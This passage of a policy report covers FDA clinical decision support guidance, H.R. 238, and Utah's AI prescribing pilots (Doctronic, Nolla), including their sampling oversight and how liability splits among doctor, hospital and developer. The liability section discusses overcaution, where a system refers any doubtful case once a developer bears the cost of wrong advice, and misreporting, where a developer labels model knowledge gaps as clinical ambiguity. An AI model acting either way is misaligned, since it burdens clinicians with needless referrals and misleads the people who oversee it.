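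Software that lists treatments meets the third criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives a single specific recommendation doesn't. The FDA still doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this new position "a bit confusing" and says the 2022 guidance clearly treated software with a single output as a device.

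In an example that closely resembles the ward's system, the FDA won't enforce the device rules for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a regulated device. Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis also remains a regulated device, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

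The ward's case is less clear, because some doctors could reasonably choose the strong drug. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". This gives developers a reason to claim that only one option is appropriate, even for patients whose doctors most need to see the alternative. A ranked list of the three options would be the safer design under the third criterion.

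For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data it used and how well it performed. The output should include relevant facts about the patient, identify anything important that is unknown, and put the most useful information first to avoid overloading the reader. The ward's better display, with its question about travel, fits this advice well.

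The third criterion no longer rules out software for urgent decisions, but the FDA still considers urgency under the fourth, because doctors in a hurry have less time to question advice. Arnold & Porter wrote in January that the agency had removed its discussion of automation bias. In March, however, Faruq and Deoras described automation bias as part of the reasoning behind the fourth criterion. They included errors of omission, in which a doctor fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The criterion concerns what the software allows doctors to review and doesn't require evidence that they review it.

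The FDA may put more weight on monitoring after release. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for repeated benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sampled cases, and checks for declining performance. The discussion paper also distinguishes between a function that gives a risk score and one that directs an action. The discussion paper is not guidance and is not binding.

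### H.R. 238 and the Utah pilots

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, subject to government authorisation. LaRocco and colleagues describe it as the first bill on autonomous AI prescribing. In July 2026, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that state and federal laws still technically didn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

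Utah has waived its own rules for selected companies. Its first pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers 30- to 90-day renewals of about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, physicians would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would check only a random sample.

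TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. At these rates, reviewers would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals and 87 referrals per 1,000 requests.

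These figures measure agreement, and the reviewers judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, the reviewing physician might not have known to ask either. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside security test had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

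The state has since dropped two drugs from the Doctronic programme but kept it running, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% each month.

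Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla's app can move to the next phase only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no patient who should not receive the drug. Passing the second condition is weak evidence of safety when few such patients are tested. If 10 of the first 100 patients should not receive the drug, an app that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%. The later spot checks can also miss rare mistakes. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contained a serious error, a 10% sample would include at least one of the five only 41% of the time. This level of checking may be acceptable for acne creams, but drugs with more dangerous side effects would need larger samples and a record of what happened to patients.

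### Who may be liable

A bad outcome doesn't by itself make anyone liable. If an estimated 10% chance of resistance is accurate, reasonable advice to give a patient the standard drug will still fail one time in ten.

The doctor may be negligent if the patient mentioned recent travel and the doctor ignored it, because courts usually ask what a reasonably competent professional would have done. Following a system's advice is not an automatic defence. The hospital may be liable if months of culture results showed that the true rate was 30% and nobody checked them. It can also be liable for its employees' mistakes. The developer may be liable if it released a faulty update that caused the error or failed to disclose a known weakness. Product liability law has not always treated software as a product, but a 2024 EU directive does.

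A doctor who rejects the advice faces the same standard. If the doctor gives the strong drug because of the patient's recent travel and the patient has a severe reaction, a record of that reason would help the doctor's defence. The log could become evidence against a doctor who rejects good advice without stating a reason.

Utah's waivers leave these questions open. They stop the state from enforcing certain rules, but according to Holland & Knight they don't shield the companies and their clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care. Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the health-law scholar Michelle Mello thinks the state's contract is unclear about how accountable the company is if errors injure patients, TechTarget reports.

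The case for holding the professional responsible is that they see the patient and have the last chance to stop a mistake. Responsibility gives them a reason to check the advice. But doctors who expect blame mainly for overruling the system may follow it too often, and those who expect blame for following it may reject good advice. Responsibility also achieves little when the professional has no real opportunity to check. For example, each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, but in the last phase a clinician may review only one in ten.

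A hospital chooses the system, sets its thresholds, decides how many patients each doctor has to see, and holds the logs. A single doctor sees too few patients to tell whether bad outcomes are due to the model or to chance, while the hospital can compare hundreds of cases. If the hospital had to pay when it failed to monitor the system properly, it would have a reason to check its monitoring. It might also order doctors to follow every recommendation, or keep fewer records that could be used against it. A legal duty to keep logs would limit how far it could cut back on records.

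The developer knows how it built and tested the model, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Liability would encourage it to test more carefully and to disclose where the system performs badly, but could also make the system too cautious. In the earlier referral example, a developer that had to pay the cost of 100 for wrong advice but none of the 13 for a referral would prefer a referral whenever there was any doubt, and senior doctors would have to handle the extra cases. The developer also can't stop a hospital from using the system on patients for whom it was never intended.

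LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty. If several treatments were defensible, responsibility would fall more naturally on the clinician who made the final choice. If the model had been trained on too few similar patients and failed to detect this, responsibility would fall on the developer. The proposal is attractive because each party would answer for what it could control. But the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. The developer also designs the software that labels them, so it would have an incentive to label gaps in the model's knowledge as clinical ambiguity.

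A more practical approach would divide responsibility according to what each party knew and could have changed. The developer would answer for faults in the model and for its accuracy claims, the hospital for choosing and monitoring the system, and the doctor for facts about the patient that they knew or should have noticed. Courts would still have to decide cases in which all three contributed, which they could do only if the log included the model version, the advice and the doctor's reason.
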